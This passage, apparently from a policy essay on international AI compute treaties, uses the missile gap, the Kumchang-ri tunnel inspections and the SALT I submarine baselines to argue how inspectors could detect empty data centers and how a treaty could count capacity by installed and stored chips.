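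The exaggeration may also have hurt the Soviet Union. According to Bird and Bird, the apparent success of its missile and satellite programs led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Better intelligence then exposed the bluff during a crisis over Berlin, when the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States. A state that exaggerated its computing power could likewise provoke competitors into building faster or tightening the export controls that limit its chip supply.

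The missile gap shows that a state can benefit for several years from a rival's overestimate, particularly if it has some real achievements. The overestimate collapsed once the United States could photograph most of Soviet territory. Trackers already have such photographs of data center sites, so empty sites are unlikely to mislead them for that long. But public analysts still depend on indirect evidence, as the CIA did in 1960, to judge whether finished buildings are empty.

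### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Satellite images showed extensive digging. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, so a hidden reactor or reprocessing plant would have broken that agreement. North Korea denied the accusation and at one point demanded $300 million to let Americans see the site. In March 1999 it agreed to visits, around the time the United States promised more food aid, although American officials said the two were unrelated.

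The inspectors who visited in May found a large complex of unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the complex contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, complete or under construction, and that its tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor like North Korea's existing one at Yongbyon. A second visit in 2000 found no significant change.

No public evidence shows that North Korea dug the tunnels as a decoy, and they may have had some other military purpose. The images were accurate about the digging, but they couldn't show what the tunnels were for. Inspectors could determine the purpose within days once they had access. Images of a large building shell also can't show what the building is for.

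The inspection also could not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment program, which inspectors could not have found in the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Clearing one suspect site among 300 is very weak evidence that the other 299 are harmless.

Nine months passed between the first reports and the visit, and a similar delay could matter more for AI. Parshall's 20,000 chips would take two years to complete the training run, so inspectors could still stop it after nine months. If the facility had 100,000 chips and used them equally well, the run would take about five months and finish before inspectors arrived. Daley makes the same point about warning time. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they are too late to prevent it.

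### When an unfinished data center should count

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar question about submarines in the 1972 SALT I agreement. The agreement limited modern missile submarines and their launchers to those operational or under construction on the day of signing, plus replacements for older launchers. A protocol allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on modern submarines, but it had to retire an older launcher for each one above 740.

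This gave Soviet negotiators a reason to claim as many unfinished submarines as possible. They said they had 48 modern submarines in service or under construction, several more than American intelligence had counted, and the two governments settled the baseline by bargaining. If the baseline had been 50 launchers lower, the Soviet Union would have had to retire 50 more old launchers to reach the same limit. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, had a stricter rule that counted the launchers on a new submarine once it had begun sea trials.

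For data centers, the choice of rule could matter far more. In April 2026, Stargate's American sites had more than 9 GW planned but only about 0.3 GW operating. If a treaty froze capacity that month and counted planned sites in full, Stargate could still grow about thirtyfold. If the treaty counted only operating capacity, Stargate would have to abandon several half-built campuses.

The cost of raising a baseline also depends on when a data center starts to count. If it counted from groundbreaking, developers could clear land shortly before the signing and claim whole gigawatts. Finishing a shell would also be cheap. An energized building is much more expensive, but it may have no chips. Installed chips account for most of the cost, and inspectors can count them.

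Negotiators would therefore do best to calculate the baseline from chips, including those in storage, and exclude the planned capacity of unfinished buildings by default. If stored chips were left out, a state could install them later and exceed its limit. A treaty could still require states to report unfinished sites, and inspectors should monitor them, because a state could put chips in an energized hall much sooner than it could build a new campus.

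The United States might reject such a rule, since it has many unfinished data centers and would lose their planned capacity. As in SALT I, negotiators might have to allow some of them to be finished. They could limit the inflation by naming each site, fixing its capacity and setting a deadline for it to be operating. Judging by the sites in Epoch AI's original database, four years would be enough for most serious projects. A project with nothing built after four years would lose its allowance.
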